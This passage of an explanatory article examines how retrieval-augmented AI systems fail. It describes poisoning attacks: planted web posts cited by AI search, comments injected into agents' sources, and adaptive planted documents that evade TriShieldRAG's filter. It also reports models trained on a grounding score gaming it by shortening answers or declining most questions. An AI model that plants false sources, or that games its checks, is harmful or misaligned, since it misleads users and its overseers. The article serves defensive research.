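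The common responses to a failed check can then make matters worse. Microsoft's correction feature, which changes an answer to match its source, would presumably turn the correct 10 mg into 40 mg. A system that discards rejected answers and tries again would also favour the false dose. Suppose the generator writes 40 mg in 60% of its attempts and 10 mg in the other 40%. Without a check, 60% of patients get the wrong dose. If the system instead makes up to n independent attempts and shows the first one that passes, the share who get the wrong dose is

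1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ.

With three attempts, 93.6% of patients get a wrong dose and the rest get no answer. No patient gets the correct dose, because the check rejects it every time.

A generator that repeats the source but adds a warning for the patient may also score badly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested the faithfulness score from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, on 20 answers to questions that the supplied text covered only in part. Every answer scored below full marks, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The author does not consider this a flaw, because the score is meant to measure whether an answer stays within its context.

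Scored this way, "The leaflet gives 40 mg, but please confirm this with a pharmacist" would score lower than "Adults take 40 mg a day". An operator who chose a generator by its faithfulness score might therefore end up with one that gives fewer such warnings. The sample was small, though, and some checks, such as Google Cloud's, skip sentences with no fact to check.

### False sources in AI search

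On the open web, almost anyone can add a document to the knowledge base. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) tested how quickly false posts appear in AI search answers. The researchers invented ten topics, including a television show and an abstract concept, and published a post about each one on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. Every day for a week, they asked ten services three questions about each topic.

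Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the posts and 28.8% contained a marker, a detail the researchers put in the posts to trace their influence. The services cited posts on nine of the ten topics, all within the first two days. They seem to have misread the tenth topic's name. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao had the broadest coverage, while DeepSeek never cited a post.

The results were weaker for tools that search the English-language web. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four of them cited the invented concept within a week, but that other topics were mostly not cited.

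Because the topics were invented, the posts had no genuine documents to compete with. Competition from correct texts greatly reduced the success of attacks in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The study therefore shows how fast a false source can spread when nothing contradicts it, but doesn't test whether one can overturn a well-documented fact.

An attacker may not need a page of their own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines AI agents that run many web searches to write a report. The attacker in this study can only post a short text on an existing page that accepts user contributions, and tries to get the agent to recommend a particular product or other entity. The researchers identified the pages at risk by observing the agents' own searches, because these can return different pages from a search for the user's question.

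This kind of attack is hard to catch for anyone who judges a source by its website, because the citation leads to a genuine page that may be mostly accurate. If software has split the page into passages, the verifier may receive the user's comment with no sign that the site's editors did not write it.

Criminals already use false sources to reach people through AI search. In September 2026, Globes reported in *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) that search engines and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, were directing people to fake call centres posing as those of airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman (2026) reported in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* that travellers had lost thousands of dollars after Google displayed fake call-centre numbers.

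A telephone number is easy to fake in this way, because a generator is unlikely to have memorized the right one and the digits do not show who will answer. If a planted page lists a number as an airline's customer service line, an answer that repeats it is grounded and its citation is correct. A traveller who opens the cited page to check the number will find the same one there.

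## What can expose a compromised source

To find out that a source is false, someone has to compare it with outside information. A hospital could check M's altered leaflet against a reference book, an older copy of the file or the manufacturer's records. The comparison is useful only if the second source is independent, meaning that whatever made the leaflet wrong did not also make the second source wrong.

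### What makes a second source independent

Whether a source is independent depends on the kind of error. The manufacturer's website is an independent check if a hospital employee altered the hospital's copy of the leaflet, but not if the manufacturer misprinted the dose, because the website probably has the same misprint.

Suppose the retriever finds five pages about M:

| Page | Dose | Where the figure came from |
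|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's leaflet | 10 mg | The manufacturer |
| National medicines guide | 10 mg | The regulator's own review of the trials |
| Health website A | 40 mg | A false post |
| Health website B | 40 mg | The same post |
| Health website C | 40 mg | The same post |

If the software counts pages, 40 mg wins three to two, but if it counts origins, 10 mg wins two to one. If the guide had copied the leaflet, the count by origin would be tied at one to one.

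A source that copies another adds almost no evidence. If each source has a 10% chance of giving a wrong dose, the chance that three independent sources are all wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%, and even then they might give different doses. If two of them copy the third, there is a 10% chance that all three give the same wrong dose.

Software can't easily tell which pages are copies. Reviewing earlier defences, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *TriShieldRAG* that a filter for exact duplicates removed none of the planted passages in the PoisonedRAG attack. A language model had written each passage separately, so the wording differed even though the false claim was the same.

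### Checking the answer with another search

An operator could send each claim to a fact-checker that runs its own search for outside information, but this fact-checker is also a RAG system, so false passages can mislead it too.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested fact-checkers that retrieve passages about a claim and decide whether the passages support it, refute it or leave it unsettled. They chose 100 claims from each of four datasets, using only claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from genuine passages. They planted five false passages per claim in the collection that the fact-checkers searched. Across 11 models, the attack produced the wrong verdict for an average of 86% of claims when the fact-checker retrieved five passages. The average was still 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine.

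On one dataset, a single planted passage in a collection of 5.4 million misled Llama-3.3-70B on 58% of claims. An agent that wrote its own search queries did no better, misjudging 88 to 94% of claims when each had five planted passages. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist more. Style offered little help in spotting the planted passages. A fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000, along with two of 2,000 genuine passages.

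These results show that a second search adds little protection if it uses the same compromised collection. They don't rule out fact-checking against a collection that the attacker cannot edit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how accuracy changes as more of the evidence becomes false. They gave fact-checking systems 638 claims with three documents each, then replaced none, one, two or all three documents with false ones. The systems chose one of six labels, from "true" to "false" plus "uncertain", and only an exact match counted as correct. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy when the false documents were genuine ones with key facts altered.

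| Method | None altered | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Arguments for and against (RAFTS) | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| A separate check of each fact (SAFE) | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Assessment in several stages (STEEL) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Accuracy fell sharply when one document was altered, even though the other two were genuine. The more elaborate methods did worse than a single direct judgement when any document was altered. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other model in the study, RAFTS was the most accurate method when all three documents were altered, but it was right only 12.2% of the time.

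Documents with altered facts did more damage on average than the three other kinds of false evidence in the study, including documents with instructions to the model. With GPT-5.4, STEEL was right 42.8% of the time when all three documents contained such instructions and 6.3% of the time when all three had altered facts. A system that resists planted instructions may therefore still accept an altered fact, such as a false dose.

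### Answering from each passage separately

When a generator reads all the passages together, one false passage can influence how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this by having the generator answer the question using only one passage or small group of passages at a time. If the generator finds nothing relevant there, it replies "I don't know". The software then combines the answers.

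For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker can add at most k′ passages, which push the same number of genuine passages out of the search results. Among the genuine passages that remain, let a be the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the result if

a − b > k′,

because each planted passage adds at most one vote.

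Suppose a question about M retrieves ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine passages, four give 10 mg, one has a misprint of 100 mg and four don't mention the dose. The lead is 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the number of planted passages (k′ = 1), so 10 mg wins whatever the planted passage contains. If the question instead retrieves two genuine passages that give 10 mg and three planted copies of the false 40 mg dose, the lead is 2, which is less than k′ = 3. The guarantee no longer applies, and 40 mg wins the vote.

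Free-text answers are harder to combine because "10 mg" and "ten milligrams a day" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It then asks the generator to answer from the common keywords alone, without the passages. A keyword survives if its count reaches

μ = min(αn, β),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. A keyword then needs two mentions if ten passages answer the question, but only one if five do. Among five answers about M, a single "40 mg" would survive along with "10 mg", and the generator would have to choose between them. Another version combines the passages' predictions for each next word, and no passage can add more than 1 to a word's total.

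Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version of RobustRAG with the small model Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. They could prove that it would answer at least 38% correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage out of ten. When they planted a PoisonedRAG passage, RobustRAG answered 72% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 15%. Ordinary RAG answered 16% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 80%.

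The guarantee assumes that useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones, so it drops to zero when five of the ten passages are planted. It also counts every passage outside the attacker's control as a separate vote, so it does not protect against a mistake that many honest websites have copied from one another.

Judging passages separately can also weaken genuine evidence. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each passage alone and then combined the verdicts by vote, the attack's success rate rose by 21.3 percentage points on average. Half of the ten passages were planted, a share that RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover, but the researchers suggest another reason for the rise. A genuine passage often covers only part of a claim and is judged "not enough information", while the planted passages were written to settle the claim. Voting on groups of similar passages reduced the attack's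 success rate but did not prevent the attack.

Questions that need several passages pose the same difficulty. If a user asks whether someone with nephritis can take M, a generator that reads the kidney warning and the glossary entry separately may answer "I don't know" both times.

### Weighting sources by reliability

A vote can give more weight to sources that are usually right. The simplest approach is to set the weights by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system for health information that multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source. The score is 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A planted blog post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.45, below the 0.54 of a government page with a similarity of 0.6. The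 researchers assumed these weights rather than learning them from data, and they don't claim the weights are the best possible.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate the weights instead. Their system, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. Give all N sources the same weight.
2. Ask each source a set of test questions separately, and treat the answer with the most weight behind it as correct.
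3. Calculate each source's reliability w, the share of its answers that match those winning answers. Answers of "I don't know" don't count.
4. Change its weight to Nw − 1, and repeat the vote until the weights settle.

RA-RAG then uses these weights to answer users' questions. It starts with the most reliable source and continues until it has found four with relevant answers, then takes a weighted vote. A grounding check, AlignScore, discards answers that a source's own passages do not support, which helps ensure that each vote reflects what the source contains.

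In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Two sources gave November 2018, and one gave the correct answer, November 2017. A majority vote chose 2018. RA-RAG's weighted vote chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the correct one at 0.89.

The method also gave reasonable estimates for real sources. It rated one politician's statements as 17.5% reliable, and human fact-checkers had found 16.5% of them true. For a social media account that posts breaking news, the method's estimate was 66.0% and the fact-checkers' figure was 73.8%.

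However, the estimates depend on the sources being judged. Suppose the three websites with the false dose of M also copy one another's false answer to every test question, while the two honest sources give the true one. The websites win every vote in the first round, so each gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. The honest sources each get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Repeating the vote with these weights gives the same false answers. To avoid this, the operator would need to know some of the correct answers in advance or recognise the copies.

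Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. They also warn that a reliable source may suddenly start publishing falsehoods, for instance after someone hacks its account. The altered leaflet is this kind of source. It would have one of the highest weights in the hospital's knowledge base until the next update.

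### Consistency across documents and agreement among models

A system can also look for documents that disagree with the others. The Tampere evaluation agent included this kind of comparison in its trust score. But disagreement alone doesn't show which document is false, and honest sources can disagree because they take different viewpoints.

Mohanty and colleagues combined a consistency test with two other defences. Their system, TriShieldRAG, first screens documents for signs of poisoning. It then gives each retrieved document a trust score based on its source, its relevance and how many words it shares with the other documents. Finally, three language models from different companies answer the question from the documents that remain. If no two agree, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and has the models answer once more.

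The researchers tested TriShieldRAG against the original PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, again with five planted documents for each of 100 questions. It cut the success rate of this fixed attack from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of this protection came from the first filter.

They then tested an attacker who knew how the filter worked. All 500 planted documents evaded it. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%. The defence therefore gave no useful protection against this attacker on either dataset. Adapting the documents did weaken the attack, however. Against an undefended system on Natural Questions, the adapted documents succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the original ones.

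The consistency test failed because the planted documents all made the same false claim and so shared more words than the genuine documents did. The researchers had expected honest documents to look more consistent as long as they were in the majority. On Natural Questions, planted documents began to score as more consistent than genuine ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved text. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. The researchers' formula for predicting the threshold failed, so an operator would have to measure it for each collection.

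The defence even had help in the test, because the software labelled the planted documents as untrusted, which lowered their trust scores. Mohanty and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, since the system was supposed to identify untrustworthy documents itself.

To see how the models' agreement changed, the researchers bypassed the filter and controlled how many of the five retrieved documents were planted:

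| Planted documents | Attack success | Average agreement among the models | Questions where the system discarded a genuine document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement was highest, at 0.96, when the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The three models came from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta and had different training, but they all read the same passages. If all five passages give M's dose as 40 mg, the models are likely to agree on 40 mg even if that dose is wrong, so their agreement shows only that the passages are consistent.

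When genuine and planted documents were mixed, the models sometimes disagreed, but the system's response could make the answer worse. It discarded the document with the lowest trust score, which could be the genuine one, and asked the models again. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading passages separately, as RobustRAG does, is a better way to get independence than using models from different companies.

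### Signals inside the generator

A planted passage may also affect how the generator processes its evidence. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, looked for such effects in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each part of its input when it produces the next word. They added up the attention that Llama-3.1-8B paid to each retrieved document, divided by the document's length, and converted the results into shares that sum to 1. If ŵₖ is the share of document k, the spread of attention is the entropy

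H = −Σ ŵₖ log ŵₖ.

If five documents receive equal shares of attention, H is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). If one document receives 80% and the others 5% each, H falls to 0.78. The researchers found that attention was more concentrated when some documents were planted, and that the planted ones received a larger share.

Their detector, D-SCAN, is a simple classifier trained on this and related measurements. In tests on three sets of questions, two of the five retrieved documents came from the PoisonedRAG attack. D-SCAN's AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 when it analysed ten generated answers per question, and 0.80 to 0.88 with only one. It also worked when the planted documents had failed to change the answer, so it could warn an operator before an attack did harm.

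The model's confidence would have been a poor warning sign. False answers produced by the attack had higher average word probabilities than answers from clean documents and varied less when the model answered the same question repeatedly.

D-SCAN needs no second source on M, but concentrated attention shows only that one passage dominates the answer, which doesn't mean the passage is false. The test questions required facts from several documents, so the generator would normally spread its attention across them. A question about M's dose may need only the leaflet. The generator would then probably concentrate on P1 whether it gives 10 mg or 40 mg, leaving D-SCAN little basis for distinguishing the true dose from the false one. Ren and colleagues tested only one kind of planted document, and the failure of TriShieldRAG's filter shows why a detector also needs testing against an attacker who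 knows how it works. D-SCAN also requires access to the generator's internals, which providers of commercial models often don't give.

### Provenance records and tracing back

When only one document contains a fact, the document's history may be the best outside evidence. A provenance record lists who supplied the document, who approved it and what has changed since. For each approved leaflet, the hospital could store a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing 10 mg to 40 mg would change the fingerprint, and the software could block the file until a pharmacist approved it again. The record has to be stored where people who can edit the leaflet cannot access it.

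A fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since approval, but not whether a dose was already wrong or an approved leaflet is now out of date. Finding those errors requires comparing the file with another source of the same fact.

Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGShield, a system that makes this comparison for numbers. They considered an insider who changes a figure in a genuine document, such as by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edited document's embedding was almost identical to the original's, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a detector based on embeddings would miss the change. RAGShield extracts the figures, compares them with a register compiled from several sources, and checks changes against a calendar of when legitimate updates are due. A similar register for medicines could flag a dose of 40 mg if other authorities gave 10 mg and nobody had announced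 a change.

After a wrong answer reaches a user, the operator can try to trace it to the document that caused it. This is much easier if the system kept the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. The operator can remove one passage at a time and repeat the question until the false dose disappears. Citations give a starting point, but the model may have cited a passage it did not use. If several planted passages can each produce the false answer, removing one at a time will not reveal them, and the operator must test passages separately or in groups.

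A tool called RAGForensics partly automates this search by repeatedly using a language model to identify planted texts already in the knowledge base. Mohanty and colleagues regard such tools as a complement to live defences, because those tools work only once someone suspects an attack. If the system has stored its earlier answers for reuse, the false dose can keep appearing until the operator deletes both the planted document and those answers.

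### The cost of protection and the answers lost to it

Defences can reject good evidence as well as bad. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks, and its results for Natural Questions show both effects. The table compares PoisonedRAG with Phantom, an attack meant to make the system refuse to answer. Phantom failed because the retriever did not find its planted passages, so its column roughly shows how each defence behaves when the documents are clean.

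| Defence | Attacker's answer, PoisonedRAG | Correct answer, PoisonedRAG | Correct answer, Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 99% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 60% | 27% | 96% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 25% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 82% |

TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious clusters of documents and then has the model assess the rest, gave the best protection against PoisonedRAG. But with Phantom, where there was almost nothing to defend against, its accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than the undefended system's. If attacks are rare, the defence could therefore cause an operator to lose more correct answers than the attacks would, though an operator might accept that loss if they expect many attacks or consider a false answer far worse than no answer.

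The PoisonedRAG attack planted nearly all the retrieved passages in the prompt, so many of TrustRAG's correct answers probably came from what the model learned in training. That knowledge would not help with an obscure medicine.

TriShieldRAG had a similar problem. Even when no documents had been planted, it discarded a genuine one on 11 of 100 questions, usually because the three models had worded the same fact differently. It also makes three calls to language models per question, and up to six when the models disagree, while an undefended system makes one.

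RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG in Xiang and colleagues' tests. It took less than ten times as long, despite generating ten separate answers, because each call reads only one passage. RA-RAG makes fewer calls by consulting few sources. With 1,000 sources, stopping after four relevant ones reduced the average number of calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

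Extra computation did not reliably protect against compromised sources in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and clean evidence, checking each fact separately used about 8,400 tokens per correct verdict, while a single direct judgement used 2,000. When all three documents had altered facts, the figures rose to 71,900 and 14,100, mainly because so few verdicts were correct.

If M's leaflet is the only document that gives the dose, a vote among passages can't help because there is no other document to compare it with. The hospital's money is better spent on a fingerprint of the approved file, which costs almost nothing.

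## What an omission is and why the check's score cannot show it

A fingerprint protects M's leaflet from tampering, but an answer based on the genuine leaflet can still harm a patient by leaving out the kidney warning. An omission is the absence from an answer of something that the reader needed and the task called for. A grounding check examines only what the answer contains, so its score does not show that the warning is missing.

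### What the answer should have contained

M's leaflet may also describe the colour of the tablets, and an answer about how to take them is better without it. A pharmacist who only wants to confirm the usual dose may not need the kidney warning, but a patient about to take the medicine does. To call a missing fact an omission, one needs a list R of the facts that this reader required. Then

completeness = (facts in R that the answer contains) / (all facts in R).

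For the patient's question, R consists of the dose, the kidney warning and the advice about food. Leaving out any other fact is legitimate brevity and does not lower completeness.

Researchers have made such lists in different ways. Kim and colleagues took theirs from expert answers, which they divided into "must-have statements", facts essential to an adequate answer. Their 200 medical questions had 1,924 of these, nearly ten per question. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts the facts from documents retrieved for the question, so its list cannot include anything the search missed.

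Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, judged AI-written notes on medical consultations against the facts established in each consultation. They acknowledge that this standard is stricter than good practice, since a concise note can legitimately omit some facts. They also found that models disagree about which facts matter. When two models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 with written grading rules, but that comparison used a different pair of models and more details.

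### Where the missing fact was lost

A patient may receive the same incomplete answer for three different reasons:

| Where the fact was lost | What happened to the kidney warning |
|---|---|
| Generation | P2 was in the prompt, but the generator left it out |
| Retrieval | P2 was in the knowledge base, but the retriever did not find it |
| Knowledge base | No document in the knowledge base contained the warning |

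The verifier has P2 only in the first case. Finding the omission would require another search in the second case and a source from outside the knowledge base in the third.

Kim and colleagues traced must-have statements through a medical RAG system. The 16 passages retrieved for each question covered only 40.7% of the statements. The passages that the models went on to cite covered even fewer, 30.6% for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then measured how many of the statements each model's answers contained, with and without RAG:

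| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without RAG | GPT-4o, with RAG | Llama, without RAG | Llama, with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Overall, RAG lowered completeness by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama. When the retriever did not find the evidence, the models apparently left out facts they would otherwise have supplied from memory.

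The gains in the first row are partly circular, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it. The losses in the last row aren't circular, because retrieval took place before the models wrote anything. Newer models may lose less.

Better retrieval helped only slightly, if at all. Kim and colleagues improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, then tested Llama on 45 other cases. Completeness was 45.4%, compared with 44.2% for ordinary RAG, a difference that could be due to chance.

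### Why leaving out a fact does not lower the score

If an answer makes n claims and the passages support s of them, its groundedness is s/n. This formula does not include the list R. If the passages support every claim, the score is 1. Removing some of those claims leaves the score at 1, as long as at least one remains, because the passages still support each remaining claim. This assumes only that the verifier judges each claim separately and correctly.

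| Answer about M | Groundedness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, kidney warning and food | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Dose and food | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Dose only | 1/1 | 1/3 |

Deleting an unsupported claim raises the score from s/n to s/(n − 1), provided that the answer contains at least one supported claim. This is desirable when the deleted claim is false. But suppose the retriever misses P2 and the generator supplies the kidney warning from its training. The answer is complete, but its groundedness is only 2/3 because no retrieved passage supports the warning. Deleting the warning raises groundedness to 2/2 but lowers completeness to 2/3 and makes the answer dangerous, even though the verifier was correct that the warning was unsupported.

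With a verifier that makes mistakes, even supported claims can be worth leaving out. If claim i has a probability pᵢ of passing, the expected score is the average,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

This average cannot exceed the highest pᵢ, so an answer gets the highest expected score by stating only the claim most likely to pass. Suppose the dose has a 98% chance of passing, the advice about food 95%, and the kidney warning 80%, perhaps because the generator has reworded it. The full answer has an expected score of 0.91. Dropping the warning raises this to 0.965, and giving only the dose raises it to 0.98.

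### What happens when developers optimise the score

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of its sentences that a verifier judged supported. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They also tested two common safeguards, a penalty for departing too far from the original model and another for copying from the passages. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct short answers each.

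| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correct short answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Score only | 98.9% | 13.7 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Score, with penalty for departing from the original | 92.3% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Score, with penalty for copying | 92.0% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training on the score alone made the answers less than a fifth as long, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. With a penalty for copying, the model instead declined to answer most questions.

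Pham and colleagues' own method gives credit to individual sentences, but only if the passages support the sentence, the model did not copy it and it adds something to the question. In tests on four models and five datasets, the method reduced the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences. The method removes much of the incentive to say less, but it doesn't favour the facts readers need most, so the advice to take M with food could earn as much credit as the kidney warning.

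The score can also mislead an operator choosing between existing models. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked six models to explain decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data. For each decision, software could list every fact a good explanation should contain, such as the laps on which drivers changed tyres. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 89%, but gave only 46% of the required facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of supported claims, 82%, but gave 84% of the facts. When Santillana combined the two measures, grok-4.3 came last and Claude first.

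A model with a high share of supported claims can also have high coverage. In English, grok-4.3 gave 84% of the facts and came first on the combined measure. But when Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%, and only two improved.

### Whether a misleading answer makes a false claim

One could object that the missing-warning answer implies a false claim. A patient who reads "Adults take 10 mg of M a day, with food" will probably conclude that any adult can take M, which contradicts P2. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners draw such inferences because they expect a speaker to give them as much information as they need. If so, perhaps a good enough grounding check should reject the answer.

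The objection is right about what the patient will conclude, but a claim-by-claim check never tests that conclusion. Software splits the answer into a claim about the dose and a claim about food, and the passages support both. Neither claim contains the false implication, which comes from the absence of a warning in the answer as a whole. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, similarly warns that a split that preserves a text's truth may not preserve what the text implies.

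Implications can also depend on how true statements are combined. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) give this example in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

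Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model rewrote each summary with the same events in a different order, which changed the apparent causes of events. FActScore had an AUC of 0.50 at telling the accurate summaries from the misleading ones, the same as guessing. GPT-4o mini, which judged each text as a whole, did better, with an AUC of 0.64. The rewritten summaries were misleading because of their order rather than omissions, but FActScore failed because it checks claims one at a time, which is also why it would miss the implication about M.

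Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list the inferences readers are likely to make, then checking those too. Models can learn to recognise implied meanings, and *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) provides training examples that distinguish what a passage states from what it only implies. For M, the list might include "Any adult can take M", which the check could reject if the retriever had found P2.

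It is hard to decide which inferences to test. A patient might also infer that M is safe with alcohol, during pregnancy and with every other medicine. If the leaflet doesn't cover these subjects, a strict check would find all these inferences unsupported and flag even the good answer. To avoid this, someone would have to decide which inferences matter to the patient, which takes the same judgement as deciding which facts belong in R.

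### Accurate medical answers that mislead

In the ICML position paper *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) report such omissions in two widely used services, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. They examined the services' answers to 178 health queries, 39 of which were about 13 medical conditions whose existence or definition is disputed, such as "Schoenfeld's Syndrome". Both services always mentioned the dispute when the query was just the condition's name. When the query asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in only 56% of responses and Perplexity in 69%. The researchers note that the original sources did mention the dispute, so the services seem to have dropped it during generation.

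Other facts were lost in retrieval. The researchers asked why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. On average, only 16% of the different web pages Google cited for a procedure appeared in both answers. For Perplexity, the figure was 31%. When asked about a procedure's complications, Google gave their frequency in 4% of responses and Perplexity in 5%. An accurate list of complications that omits their frequency can frighten a patient out of a safe operation.

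Omitting a qualification can also reverse a source's message. One answer to a question about having a double mastectomy for cancer said that many patients choose it for reasons such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. The cited source said that, except in some high-risk patients, the operation was no better at preventing a recurrence than less invasive surgery.

Wong and colleagues consider the view that a system should return exactly what the user asked for, because someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested information can be patronising. They reply that people tend to search for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and that experts can use specialised tools. This is persuasive for a disputed diagnosis, where the question itself may rest on a mistake, but it doesn't settle how much unrequested information a system should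 add to every answer. The study measured only what the answers contained, so it doesn't show what patients concluded from them. Both products have changed since the researchers tested them.

A larger benchmark suggests that omissions are the main danger in medical advice from newer systems too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical RAG tools on requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Across the systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of appropriate actions. The RAG tools had the lowest error rates, so retrieval may well help overall, but a grounding check would not reveal the remaining omissions.

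### Omissions in AI-written clinical notes

Some of the most detailed evidence about omissions comes from AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. Unlike a RAG system, a scribe has no retrieval step, because its only source is the conversation. If the note omits something the doctor or patient said, the software must have dropped it when transcribing the conversation or writing the note.

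In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had doctors review notes from two commercial products. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 14 simulated consultations, then compared the notes with checklists of expected facts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used the same consultations to test five scribes.

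| Audit | Systems | Omissions as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 83% and 54% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | 76.3% on average |

Some of the omissions were dangerous. One ChatGPT-4 note left out the recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital. Nine of the 13 most serious errors that Anderson and colleagues found involved omissions. For example, two scribes did not record a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

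In ordinary clinical use, the gap between omissions and invented information was smaller. Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked doctors whether an AI scribe's draft had left out anything they would have written themselves (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 2026). The doctors found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and invented information in 11.5%. Most omissions were mild. Only seven notes had an omission that posed a serious risk, while nine had invented information that did.

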